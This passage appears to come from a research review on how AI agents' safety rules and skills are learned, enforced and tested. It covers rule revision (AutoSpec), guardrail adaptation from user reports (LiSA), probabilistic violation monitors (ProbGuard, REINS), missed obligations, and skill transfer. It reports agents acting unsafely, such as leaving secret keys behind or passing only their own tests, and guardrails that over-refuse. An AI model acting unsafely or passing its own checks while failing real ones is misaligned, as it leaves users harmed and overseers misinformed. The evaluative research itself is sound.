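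The method also depended on detailed descriptions of how each world works. When Gallego gave the models minimal descriptions, they couldn't come up with alternative routes, and the warnings didn't help. The prompts also told the model that the game was called Boat Race or Sokoban, so it may have recognised a published benchmark. Prior knowledge alone wasn't enough, since the model often behaved unsafely under the fixed instruction, but a single warning might have helped it recall what the benchmark was testing. Testing the model in a new world with unfamiliar hazards would show how much it had learned from the warnings.

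## Revising enforced safety rules from labelled records

EPO-Safe writes its rules into a prompt, where the agent may ignore them. Mistakes in the rules matter more when a program enforces them, because the program applies bad rules as reliably as good ones.

An enforced rule usually has a trigger and a condition. The trigger selects the events to inspect, such as every call to a Python tool. The condition combines predicates, which are yes-or-no tests written in code. A predicate might test whether a command deletes files. If the condition is true, the program blocks the action or asks a person to approve it.

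Experts normally write these rules before the agent starts work, and a fixed rule can be so broad that it blocks harmless actions or so narrow that it misses harmful ones. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in expert-written rules. For an agent that runs Python code, the rules caught 37 of 38 unsafe trajectories but also flagged 31 safe ones. For a simulated household robot, they flagged no safe trajectories but missed 35 of 52 unsafe ones. Enforced rules can also become outdated, as stored skills can.

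Precision is the share of flagged trajectories that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe trajectories that the rules flag. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Python rules had a precision of 54% and a recall of 97%, for an F1 of 0.70. The robot's rules had a precision of 100% and a recall of 33%, for an F1 of 0.49.

### How AutoSpec edits a rule

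AutoSpec, the system that Ma and colleagues built, starts from the experts' rules and a set of trajectories that people have labelled safe or unsafe. In everyday use, the labels could come from users who approve or reject an agent's actions. A label covers a whole trajectory, so it doesn't show which step was harmful. AutoSpec then repeats five steps:

1. It runs the current rules on all the labelled trajectories and flags a trajectory if any rule fires at any step.
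2. It collects the false alarms, where the rules are too broad, and the missed dangers, where they are too narrow.
3. It uses inductive logic programming to find predicates that separate the missed dangers from the false alarms.
4. It turns these predicates into candidate edits. An edit can add a condition or an exception to a rule, remove a condition, or add another rule. Some candidates combine several edits.
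5. It tests every candidate on all the labelled trajectories and keeps the one with the highest F1, if that improves on the current rules. Otherwise it stops.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns if-then statements in formal logic from examples. Given background facts and sets of positive and negative examples, it looks for a hypothesis that, together with the facts, implies every positive example and none of the negative ones. In AutoSpec, the facts record which predicates are true at each step, the missed dangers are the positive examples, and the false alarms are the negative ones. ILASP, an existing ILP program, then searches for the combination of the fewest predicates that fits these examples.

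Suppose the coding agent's only rule blocks the deletion of build directories. The rule has wrongly blocked two deletions when no job was running, and it has failed to block the deletion of a data folder that a job was reading.

| Trajectory | Deletes files | Build directory | Data folder | A job is reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed danger | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| First false alarm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
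| Second false alarm | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All three trajectories include deleting files, so that condition can't distinguish them. The conditions "data folder" and "a job is reading the folder" both can, and they are equally short. The fifth step may decide between them. If the record also contains harmless deletions of data folders, a rule against deleting data folders would raise false alarms and score lower. Without such deletions, AutoSpec has no basis for choosing the better rule, which forbids deleting a folder while a job is reading it.

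AutoSpec also depends on people to write the predicates, 16 to 24 for each type of agent in these tests. If no predicate checks whether a job is reading a folder, AutoSpec can't learn a rule about that. Ma and colleagues suggest that the errors left over at the end show where a new predicate would help.

Another limit is that each rule is checked against one step at a time. In one of the paper's examples, AutoSpec learns a rule to flag a script that reads credentials and contacts an outside computer. The script does these things at different steps, but under the paper's definition, a rule fires only if both predicates are true of the same step. To catch the script, at least one predicate would have to keep track of what happened earlier, which the framework allows.

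### When to accept a missed danger

AutoSpec accepts an edit that raises F1 even if the new rule fails to flag an unsafe trajectory that the old rule flagged. Suppose that 40 of 200 labelled trajectories are unsafe. A rule flags 50 trajectories, of which 30 are unsafe, so its precision is 30/50 = 60% and its recall is 30/40 = 75%. An exception for temporary files then removes 15 false alarms and one correct alarm, leaving 34 flagged trajectories, of which 29 are unsafe. Precision rises to 85% and recall falls to 72.5%. F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.78, so AutoSpec would accept the exception.

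Whether to accept an exception that removes 15 false alarms but loses one correct alarm depends on what the agent did in the missed case. If it deleted a file that somebody can restore from a backup, 15 fewer interruptions are probably worth it. They may even improve safety, because people who see too many false alarms tend to approve everything. If the agent leaked customer records, the designer should look for a narrower exception or have a person review such cases. F1 treats both cases the same. The score would still rise slightly, to 0.68, if the exception lost seven correct alarms to remove the same 15 false ones.

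The trade-off also depends on how common unsafe trajectories are. They make up 20% of the labelled set, but might make up only 10 in 10,000 in ordinary work. If the rule's error rates stayed the same, the exception would cut false alarms per 10,000 trajectories from about 1,250 to 310, and the rule would miss an average of 0.25 more unsafe trajectories. That is roughly 3,700 fewer false alarms for each additional miss, compared with 15 in the labelled set. A designer who knows these rates and how serious each kind of error is can weigh the errors directly instead of relying on F1.

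### How well the revised rules worked

Ma and colleagues used 191 trajectories from the Python agent and 100 from the robot. They compared AutoSpec with the experts' rules, a language model that judged trajectories after seeing ten labelled examples, a version of AutoSpec without ILP, and random edits. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Method | Python agent | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rules | 0.698 | 0.493 |
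| Language model | 0.813 | 0.881 |
| Random edits | 0.692 | 0.493 |
| AutoSpec without ILP | 0.480 | 0.667 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 0.933 |

Ma and colleagues describe these as results on held-out trajectories, but this is doubtful. The robot's results cover all 52 unsafe trajectories in the data, which would leave no unsafe ones to learn from. AutoSpec's two scores are also identical to its scores on the trajectories it learned from. In a separate test that held out 30% of the trajectories, it scored 0.957 for the Python agent and 0.842 for the robot. These figures are a better guide and still well above those for the experts' rules, though the robot's held-out set had only 30 trajectories.

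The Python test may also have been too easy. The safe trajectories came from a language model prompted to avoid triggering security predicates, which probably made them easier to tell apart from the unsafe ones. In the comparison with the language model, AutoSpec learned from many more than ten examples.

A clearer advantage of AutoSpec is that people can read and correct its rules. Ten practitioners rated how easily they could modify each method, giving AutoSpec's rules 4.83 out of 5 and the language model 2.73. They didn't rate the experts' original rules, so it is unclear whether the revisions made the rules harder to understand.

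### LiSA: waiting for more evidence

AutoSpec uses ILP to find a combination of predicates that fits every counterexample, so a single wrong label can lead it to choose the wrong predicates. Ma and colleagues didn't test it with mistaken labels. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) assume that some labels will be wrong. Their system adapts a guardrail, here a language model that decides whether to allow or refuse a request, without changing the model's weights. Users report some of the guardrail's mistakes.

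After each day, a stronger language model turns the new reports into at most three broad policies in ordinary language. One such policy allows people in confidential jobs to share public information, such as event schedules. LiSA counts the reports that support a policy (s) and those that contradict it (c), and calculates

confidence = 5% quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

A policy's confidence is the value that its true accuracy has a 95% probability of exceeding, assuming every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand. The guardrail receives a policy only if its confidence is at least 0.55. With no reports against it, a policy has a confidence of 0.22 after one report in favour, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five, so it needs five to qualify. Each report against the policy increases the number of reports in favour that it needs.

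| Reports against | Reports in favour needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 15 |

LiSA is conservative because a new policy doesn't change the guardrail's decisions until it has enough support. However, the old behaviour isn't always safer. For example, after a single report of a crashed test job, LiSA would write a policy about running jobs but wouldn't yet give it to the guardrail.

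LiSA treats conflicting reports as a sign that a broad policy covers two different situations. It groups similar cases, and if a group contains both allowed and refused requests, it writes a pair of narrow local rules that point out the differences. In one example, it was acceptable to mention that a friend had attended a public lecture but not that he had attended a meeting of a radical fringe group. Local rules don't need to reach the confidence threshold because they are meant to flag distinctions that a broad policy would miss.

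LiSA relies on the threshold to limit the influence of mistaken reports, without trying to identify them. Kim and colleagues tested this on two privacy benchmarks and one with harmful agent tasks. The guardrail judged 50 or 60 requests a day for up to ten days and received corrections for its mistakes. The researchers flipped some of the corrections at random, then tested the guardrail on other scenarios. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for allowing and refusing.

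| Method | No flipped corrections | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guardrail | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Stored cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad policies, as in ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

With 20% of corrections flipped, LiSA scored only 0.854 without the threshold. It scored 0.883 when it used the share of reports in favour, which is the same for one favourable report out of one as for 20 out of 20. With accurate corrections, the threshold hardly changed the average score, but removing the local rules lowered it to 0.931.

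The threshold is less strict than it looks because LiSA starts a new policy with one supporting report for every correction from that day that has the same verdict, whatever the correction was about. Suppose six users report wrongly refused requests in one day, each about a different matter, and only one concerns event schedules. A new policy that allows people to share event schedules would start with six supporting reports and pass at once. A single mistaken report can also create a pair of local rules if it is placed in a group with the opposite verdict, and those rules don't have to meet the threshold.

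The errors were random, as in ReasoningBank's test with simulated judges, but real mistakes often aren't. If five employees misunderstand the same privacy policy, LiSA will count five reports in favour of their misunderstanding. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong. Users will probably notice a wrongly refused request more often than a leak, so their reports may push the guardrail towards allowing more. LiSA can set a higher threshold for policies that allow things than for those that refuse them, but Kim and colleagues haven't shown how well this works.

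The LiSA paper also proves that a policy passing the threshold has an expected error rate of at most (1 − 0.55) + 0.05 = 50%. This is a very weak guarantee, although a policy with five reports in favour and none against has an expected error rate of only 14%. Both figures assume that the reports are independent tests of the policy, which LiSA's way of counting doesn't ensure.

### ProbGuard: predicting violations from samples

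AutoSpec's rules react when the agent is about to act, which may be too late. If a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on, a rule that fires after ten minutes can't prevent the violation. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a future violation so that a monitor can intervene earlier.

Their system, ProbGuard, describes each situation by a few predicates, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often one situation followed another in past trajectories and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, the same type of model that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used to describe habits. The chain gives the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe situation from its current one. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard warns the agent or stops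 it.

To allow for events that haven't happened yet, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible transition:

probability of moving from i to j = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of times situation j followed situation i, nᵢ is the number of observed transitions out of i, and kᵢ is the number of situations that could follow i. If three situations could follow i, and the unsafe one never did in 20 observed transitions, its estimated probability is 1/23, or about 4%, instead of zero.

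ProbGuard guarantees that, with enough trajectories, its estimated probability of staying safe will be within a chosen ε of the true one, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household robot would need between 530 and about 100,000 trajectories, depending on the task. For self-driving cars, the number was impractically large. A weaker guarantee, which covers only the probability ProbGuard checks, needs 185 to 1,016 trajectories, but it requires estimating transition probabilities from plain counts, which gives unseen transitions a probability of zero.

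The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The future depends only on the current situation as the predicates describe it. If the chance of a fire also depends on what is in the pan, and no predicate covers this, more samples won't correct the estimate.
- The sampled trajectories come from the same agent and the same kind of environment as the later ones. A new backbone model would make the old samples unreliable.

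Even if these hold, an ε of 0.1 is coarse. An estimated 95% chance of staying safe could mean a true chance of 85%.

The experiments used only 30 trajectories per task, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues wanted to find out whether the monitor was useful anyway. The table shows its effect on the household robot.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
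|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the robot | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the robot | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the robot | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the robot | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the robot | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the robot at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it also prevented more than four-fifths of the tasks the robot would otherwise have completed. Warning the robot instead let it change its plan, so it completed many more tasks, but more of its runs were unsafe.

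In a driving simulator, ProbGuard with a threshold of 0.7 predicted a collision or traffic violation up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but its average warning time ranged from 15.84 seconds in one scenario to 0.01 seconds in another, which is too short for the car to react.

### REINS: testing a proposed rule in simulation

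*REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests each new driving rule in a simulation instead of collecting samples until an estimate is reliable. Its planner looks up stored rules for the current traffic situation. If none fit well enough, a language model proposes one, with conditions and a recommended action such as slowing down. A learned model of traffic then predicts the next few steps if the car took that action. REINS stores the rule only if all its conditions remain true at every predicted step.

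This test makes sense if a rule's conditions describe a safe state. For "if the gap is over 25 metres, keep going", the simulation checks that the gap stays over 25 metres. But a rule meant to correct an unsafe state could fail the test because it works. For "if the gap is under ten metres, slow down", slowing down should widen the gap beyond ten metres, which would make the condition false. Passing the test doesn't in itself show that a rule prevents collisions, although the planner also simulates its best options before each decision and penalises any that lead to a collision.

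Over 1,000 simulated motorway episodes, the language model made about 39,000 proposals. The simulation rejected 18% of them, and another 2.1% had the wrong format. The rest contained only 57 different rules, which brought the total from 88 to 145. At the end, 5.67% of episodes had a collision, compared with 9.63% for a planner that kept the original 88 rules. The new rules seem to have helped, but Cui and colleagues stress that the collision rate is still too high for real roads. When they replaced the simulation's learned traffic model with one in which vehicles keep a constant speed, collisions on the motorway rose by 49%.

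REINS never removes a rule. If the language model generates the same rule again, REINS averages the two confidence values. Keeping every rule supports a guarantee that the planner won't need the language model more often as its memory grows, as long as the mix of traffic situations stays the same. The guarantee also requires that averaging never lowers a rule's confidence so far that the planner stops using it. In the experiment, the share of decisions that needed the language model fell from 70% in the first 250 episodes to 12.8% in the last 250.

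But the guarantee covers how often the planner finds a rule, not whether the rule is safe. If the traffic model was wrong about icy roads, REINS could accept a bad rule for them and keep it after the model improves. An audit of the 57 new rules found three that were too specific, and these also stay in memory. LiSA, by contrast, regroups its policies after every round, and a policy can fall back below the threshold because of contradictory reports.

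### Actions that the agent should have taken

A rule that fires on a forbidden action can't catch an agent that leaves out a necessary one. For example, an agent might be allowed to use a secret key but fail to delete its copy from a shared computer when it finishes. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, call such missing steps unfulfilled obligations, and tried to measure how common they are. They gave two coding agents tasks from a benchmark that tests whether code works and whether it is secure. The table covers only runs in which the code worked.

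| Agent's model | Unsafe runs | Runs with a forbidden action | Runs with an unfulfilled obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 33.5% | 45.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.8% | 30.0% | 56.9% |

Some runs had both faults. With GLM-5.3, about 51% of all runs were unsafe but contained no forbidden action, so even a perfect detector of forbidden actions would have missed more than 60% of the unsafe runs.

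The exact split between unfulfilled obligations and forbidden actions is less certain, because a language model assigned the labels and many failures fit either one. In one run, the agent added a "remember me" function to a website but no check for expired sessions, so an old login could remain valid too long. Feng and colleagues count the missing check as an unfulfilled obligation, but one could also count it as writing insecure login code, which is a forbidden action.

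Obligations also make it harder to learn rules from labelled trajectories. If people label the run with the leftover key unsafe, AutoSpec looks for a condition that was true at some step of that run but not in the false alarms. It might pick the use of the key, but a rule against that would block legitimate work, and agents with permission to use a key would still leave copies behind. A better rule would block the agent from finishing while the key is still on the computer, but this needs a predicate for exactly that situation.

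Language models could look for missing steps without such predicates, but they aren't yet good at it. Feng and colleagues collected 120 real trajectories with 339 unfulfilled obligations, reviewed by two software engineers, and asked 14 models to list the obligations. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49%. The three models built as guardrails each found at most 6%. Five of the general-purpose models found 43% on average if the agent finished within four steps of the first obligation arising, but only 25% if it took more than 16 steps.

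Feng and colleagues then trained a small model on 40,000 synthetic examples, and it found 58% of the obligations. In another test on 186 coding tasks, a guard model listed the missing steps when the agent first tried to finish, and the agent could then keep working. With the trained model as the guard, the share of tasks the agent completed securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, about 16 more tasks.

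## Whether learned rules and skills carry over to new situations

AutoSpec's revised rules scored lower on trajectories it hadn't learned from than on those it had, even though both came from the same agents doing the same kinds of tasks. Agents also need their rules to work in less familiar situations. Learning theory provides bounds on how badly a rule that fits past cases can do on new ones, but only under assumptions that often don't hold for agents in practice.

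### What a good fit guarantees

Suppose a rule is wrong in a fraction ε of all cases. The probability that it still fits m independent examples is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are no more than 2ᵇ rules of b bits, so the probability that any rule this bad fits by luck is at most 2ᵇ × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the Occam bound, which Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published in 1987. With probability at least 1 − δ, every b-bit rule that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most

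(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

For a 40-bit rule, 400 examples and a δ of 0.05, the bound is (27.7 + 3.0) / 400, or about 7.7%. For an 80-bit rule, it is 14.6%. The bound makes the earlier argument for short rules precise, since every extra bit doubles the number of rules that might fit by coincidence.

For the deleted directory, though, the guarantee is nearly useless. The agent has a record of 200 deletions, so the bound on the error rate of the 40-bit rule about running jobs is 15.4%. The rule "deletions are harmless" was wrong in only one of those 200 cases, or 0.5%. The agent would need more than 6,100 deletions to bring the bound for the 40-bit rule below that. The bound also gives every error the same weight, so a rule that misses every accident can still have a very low error rate.

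Written skills are much longer than 40 bits. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main instruction file had a median size of 4.8 kilobytes across more than 760,000 published skills. Even compressed to one bit per character, a file of that size would take about 4,800 bits, and the bound would stay above 100% until the agent had more than 3,300 examples. Such a skill may still work in new situations, but someone has to test it on held-out tasks to find out.

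### Clean records and rare hazards

A test on held-out tasks gives a simpler guarantee. If an agent violates a constraint in a fraction p of its runs, the probability of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 independent runs without a violation, we can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%.

For rare hazards, the 3/n rule requires many deletions. If even one crashed job per 10,000 deletions is too many, the agent needs about 30,000 clean deletions to show that it meets this limit. Most of these would also be poor tests of the constraint, because no job would be reading the folder at the time. If a job is reading the folder in one deletion out of 200, then 300 deletions include 1.5 such cases on average, and there is a 22% chance that they include none. In that case, an agent with no constraint at all would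 have the same clean record.

A tester needs far fewer trials if they create the hazard on purpose. If the agent handles 60 deletions correctly while a job is reading the folder, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 5%. Since the situation comes up in one deletion out of 200, the overall failure rate is then probably below one in 4,000. Establishing that with ordinary deletions would take 12,000 of them. But the tester has to know about the hazard already, and the staged jobs have to resemble real ones.

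### How a broad rule hides its own mistakes

Both guarantees assume that later cases come from the same source as the examples. If the mix of tasks changes, the same rule can have a different error rate. For example, a rule might be wrong about every temporary folder but right about everything else. Its error rate would be 1% at a company where temporary folders make up 1% of deletions, and 30% at a company where they make up 30%.

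The rules an agent learns also affect the data it collects later. As in the example of the deleted directory, further accidents can show that a rule is too narrow. But if the agent obeys a rule that is too broad, it never tries the harmless actions the rule forbids, so it gets no evidence that the rule is wrong.

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but won't sit on a cold one either. They showed that a learner can end up this way without any particular dislike of risk, just by repeating what worked and avoiding what didn't.

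Suppose an action gains one point nine times out of ten and loses five points otherwise, for an average gain of 0.4 points. An agent tries it repeatedly but stops permanently if its average result falls below zero. A single loss in the first five attempts is enough to make it stop, so the chance that it gives up that early is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. It then never gets the later results that could show the action was worthwhile. If an action is harmful on average but starts well, the agent keeps trying it, and later results correct its estimate.

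Denrell and March also found that the bias becomes weaker if the learner adapts more slowly or remembers less reliably. LiSA adapts more slowly when it waits for five reports before using a policy. But forgetting is a bad remedy when the danger is real, because the agent would have to repeat the accident to learn about the danger again.

If a program enforces a rule by blocking a deletion and recording the attempt, a person can later judge whether the deletion would have been harmless. AutoSpec learns from false alarms in this way. A rule in the prompt leaves less evidence, because an agent that follows it never proposes the deletion. Another option is to try the forbidden action occasionally on a copy of the system, where a mistake does no damage.

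### Four kinds of new situation

A claim that a rule "generalises" can refer to several different things:

- New instances of a familiar task, such as cleaning another project's build directory on the same server.
- New tools, such as a file manager that deletes folders through a web page instead of a shell command.
- New environments, such as another company's servers, where different jobs run and people follow different conventions.
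- Other models, as when one agent reads a rule that came from another agent's accident.

Success at one kind of transfer is weak evidence of success at the others. RIMRULE's rules helped with unseen tools, but only produced a few more correct answers. Transfer to new instances is the easiest kind to test because researchers only have to set aside part of a benchmark.

### New instances: gains in three pairings out of four

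Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, ran the largest of these tests. They used six models as agents and five of them also as extractors, which turn trajectories into skills. For each pairing, they followed the same procedure:

1. The agent attempted the first half of the tasks in a domain.
2. The extractor listed patterns of success and failure in each trajectory, then merged the lists into a single skill.
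3. The agent attempted the other half of the tasks with this skill in its prompt.

The skill improved the agent's results in 75% of the 150 pairings across five domains and worsened them in 25%. The table gives the average change for each domain.

| Domain | Average change, in points | Pairings that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | +0.5 | 47% |
| Spreadsheets | +3.6 | 13% |
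| Software repair | +2.1 | 13% |
| Web search | +2.3 | 33% |
| Tool calling | +2.9 | 17% |

Of the 37 losses, 20 were below two points, compared with 28 of the 112 gains. Each score was an average of three runs, so some of the small changes in either direction are probably noise. Still, losses on web search reached 5.7 points, and four of the six models did worse on average at household tasks when using a skill drawn from their own experience.

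A model that solves tasks well doesn't necessarily write good skills. Without a skill, GPT-5.4 scored highest on spreadsheets, but the skills it wrote helped the least there, adding 1.7 points on average. Skills from the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite added 5.9. Across all five domains, skills from the two lightweight models, Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-mini, added about 3.1 points each, while those from their larger counterparts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, added 1.8 and 2.1. This may be because a strong model assumes abilities that other agents lack, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

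Huang and colleagues also varied the share of successes in the sets of trajectories they gave one extractor. Skills extracted from failures alone were consistently the worst. For household tasks, though, the best skills came from sets made up mostly of failures, because failed attempts often revealed invalid actions and dead ends. So failed attempts seem to be a useful source of prohibitions as long as the extractor is also given successful ones.

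### A convincing rule may still be a bad one

An advantage of written rules is that people can read them before an agent uses them. Huang and colleagues tested how much reading helps, using GPT-5.4 in place of a human reviewer. They showed it 151 pairs of skills, each pair for the same agent and domain, and asked which skill would work better. It chose correctly in 46.4% of pairs, no better than guessing. When the skills' effects differed by at least five points, it usually picked the worse skill, choosing correctly only 15.8% of the time.

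Huang's team then compared good and bad skills and found three differences that predicted the results: whether the skill explained how a failure comes about, whether its instructions were specific enough to carry out, and whether it listed high-risk actions to avoid. With these criteria, the model chose correctly in 73.8% of pairs. This figure probably overstates how well the criteria work, because the researchers derived them from pairs in the same set of results and tested them on the same 151 pairs.

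Giving the criteria to the extractor was a better test. The skills it then produced did better than the originals in all nine combinations of models and domains, by 1.55 points on average. When the extractor instead followed general advice about clarity, completeness and tone, its skills got worse in six of the nine combinations.

One of the three criteria was a list of actions to avoid, which is encouraging for learning constraints. But these lists were selected for raising task success, so they mainly contained actions that made the agent fail. There would have been no reason to list an action that harms somebody else without affecting the task.

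The result also complicates human review. A person can check whether a rule is clear and its prohibition reasonable, but may be as bad as the model at predicting the rule's effect. The experiment did not test how well people choose between the skills, so this is a guess.

### SkillGen: counting new failures as well as repairs

A more reliable check is to run the agent with and without the skill. *SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this before accepting a skill. The system pairs each failed trajectory with the most similar successful one. If the two tasks are of the same type, it uses a language model to identify what the agent did in the success but left out in the failure. It then writes a skill from these comparisons and from general patterns, and revises it over up to eight rounds.

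After each round, the agent attempts a set of m verification tasks with the skill, and SkillGen compares the results with earlier attempts without it. A repair is a task that the agent failed before and now solves. A regression is a task that it solved before and now fails. The net gain is

G = repairs − regressions

SkillGen picks the version of a skill with the highest net gain (repairs minus regressions) and accepts it only if that gain is at least 2 and at least 5% of the number of verification tasks. With 100 tasks, the gain must be at least 5. A skill with 12 repairs would pass if it had 4 regressions (a net gain of 8) but not if it had 8 (a net gain of 4). If the skill fails, the agent works without it.

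RIMRULE's objective left out regressions because it considered only tasks that had failed. Counting regressions prevented some harm, since one of the rejected skills would have reduced Qwen 2.5-7B's success rate on a programming benchmark from 25.3% to 16.0%.

Ma and colleagues tested eight models on ten sets of held-out tasks. Of the 80 results, 50 improved, 25 stayed the same and 5 got worse. The unchanged results include the cases where SkillGen rejected the skill. Each model's average gain was between 3.3 and 10.1 points.

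One of the comparisons comes close to a test of new environments. The skills added an average of 7.3 points on familiar ALFWorld tasks and 9.4 on the benchmark's unseen set, so the gains didn't shrink when the setting changed. The SkillGen paper describes the unseen tasks as new types, though that set is better known for putting familiar chores in unfamiliar rooms. But ALFWorld is a household game with the same commands in every room, so its environments differ much less than two companies' servers do.

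### Why the gate still lets bad skills through

Some accepted skills caused more failures than they fixed. In a chemistry test, a skill for Mistral Nemo corrected three wrong answers but made ten correct ones wrong, and accuracy fell from 43.3% to 20.0%. On the unseen household tasks, a skill for Llama 3.1-8B fixed 51 failures and caused 57 new ones.

The size of the verification set may explain the chemistry result. SkillGen had 30 tasks to learn from and kept about nine for verification, so a net gain of two was enough to pass. If a useless skill had a 10% chance of a repair and a 10% chance of a regression on each task, it would reach that gain about 12% of the time. If eight such versions were independent, at least one would pass about 65% of the time. The versions aren't independent, since each one is a revision of the last, but picking the best of several still makes a lucky pass more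 likely.

The same problem affects one of the paper's arguments for the gate. After eight rounds, the latest version of a skill was on average 3.1 points worse than no skill, while the best version was 8.1 points better. Both figures come from the verification tasks that SkillGen used to pick the best version, so the 8.1-point gain is partly luck.

SkillGen's gate would work badly for rules about rare hazards. Suppose a rule requires the agent to check for running jobs before deleting a folder, and a job is reading the folder in one deletion out of 200. In 100 verification tasks with one deletion each, the rule would have an average of 0.5 opportunities to prevent an accident, but it needs a net gain of five tasks to pass. SkillGen would almost certainly reject it, even if it never did any harm. For SkillGen to accept such a rule, the designer would have to include many tasks with the hazard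 in the verification set and count a crashed job as a failure.

### From one model to another

Ma and Huang's team also gave skills learned from one model's trajectories to other models. They tested 120 such transfers across six models and four benchmarks. In 70% of them, the receiving model did at least as well with the skill as without it, and in 42% it improved by more than five points.

The 70% figure may overstate how well the skills transfer. If SkillGen rejected a skill, Ma and colleagues kept it in the comparison as an empty skill, which can't make a model worse and therefore counts as a transfer without loss. For instance, if SkillGen had rejected four of the 24 skills, 20 of the 120 transfers would have involved no skill, and 64 of the remaining 100 would have been without loss.

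GPT-5.4-mini wrote every skill, whichever model had produced the trajectories. The test therefore shows that lessons from one model's experience can help another, but not that agents can use skills written by one another. On the unseen household tasks, the most useful experience came from Qwen 2.5-7B, an old and small model, rather than from the strongest models.

Huang and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind with two spreadsheet skills, one from GPT-5.4's trajectories and one from those of the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B. They gave both skills to all six models. The skill from GPT-5.4 raised every model's score, by amounts ranging from 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. The skill from Qwen3.5-9B lowered GPT-5.4's score by two points. With only one skill from each source, it is hard to say whether the strength of the source model caused the difference.

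The models' trajectories suggest why a skill can suit one model and not another. Skills led GPT-5.4 to calculate values and check its results, but pushed Qwen3.5-9B towards complicated spreadsheet operations that it often failed to complete. Precautions could also help one model and hinder another. A weaker model that gets stuck halfway through a long safety procedure might have been safer with a single instruction to stop and ask.

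### OpenSkill and MUSE-Autoskill

In *OPENSKILL*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on tasks from *SkillsBench*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write skills for the tasks, then gave the files unchanged to four weaker models: Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3 Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3. They report that the skills transferred well to all four. Skills from another method, AutoSkill, made the weaker models perform worse than they did with no skill.

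This tests only whether skills carry over to other models, because OpenSkill writes a new skill for each task. It reads the task, searches the web for documentation and writes its own tests to check the result. The four models therefore used each skill on the same task Opus had written it for. The skills also came from published sources rather than from the agent's attempts at other tasks.

OpenSkill shows that an agent can't fully trust its own tests. These tests passed in 69% of tasks, but in 43% of those tasks the agent scored zero on the benchmark's hidden tests. Some of those solutions came close, but the benchmark gives no credit if even one test fails. On another benchmark, the score fell from 82.7% to 78.0% when the limit on revision rounds rose from three to ten, probably because the skills became too closely fitted to the agent's own tests.

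Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, tested whether skills carry over when the model stays the same but the software around it changes. Their agent, MUSE, writes skills while it works, tests them where possible and keeps notes on how each one performed. They gave these skills to Hermes, another agent running on GPT-5.5. Hermes solved 51.9% of tasks with them and 48.0% with skills written by people. The range of gains reported for human-written skills suggests that Hermes would have solved roughly 34% to 37% without any skills.

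Changing the agent software can matter as much as changing the model. In Li and colleagues' tests with human-written skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 60.8% of tasks in Google's command-line agent but 52.8% in the open-source agent OpenHands. A rule that works in one agent may fail in another because the second doesn't load it at the right moment.

### Skills written before the task

*SkillsBench* seems to contain the strongest evidence against skills that agents write for themselves. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to finance, and each task comes with skills that people chose and checked. Li and colleagues ran three agents without skills, with skills the agents had written, and with the curated skills.

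| Agent and model | Solved without skills | Change with self-written skills | Change with curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

However, the agents wrote these skills before attempting the tasks. In the first session, the agent read the instructions, looked at the files and wrote a skill, but was told not to solve the task. In a new session, it then attempted the task with only that skill to help it. The agent had no past attempts to draw on when it wrote the skill, so the skills could contain only what the model already knew or could find in the files.

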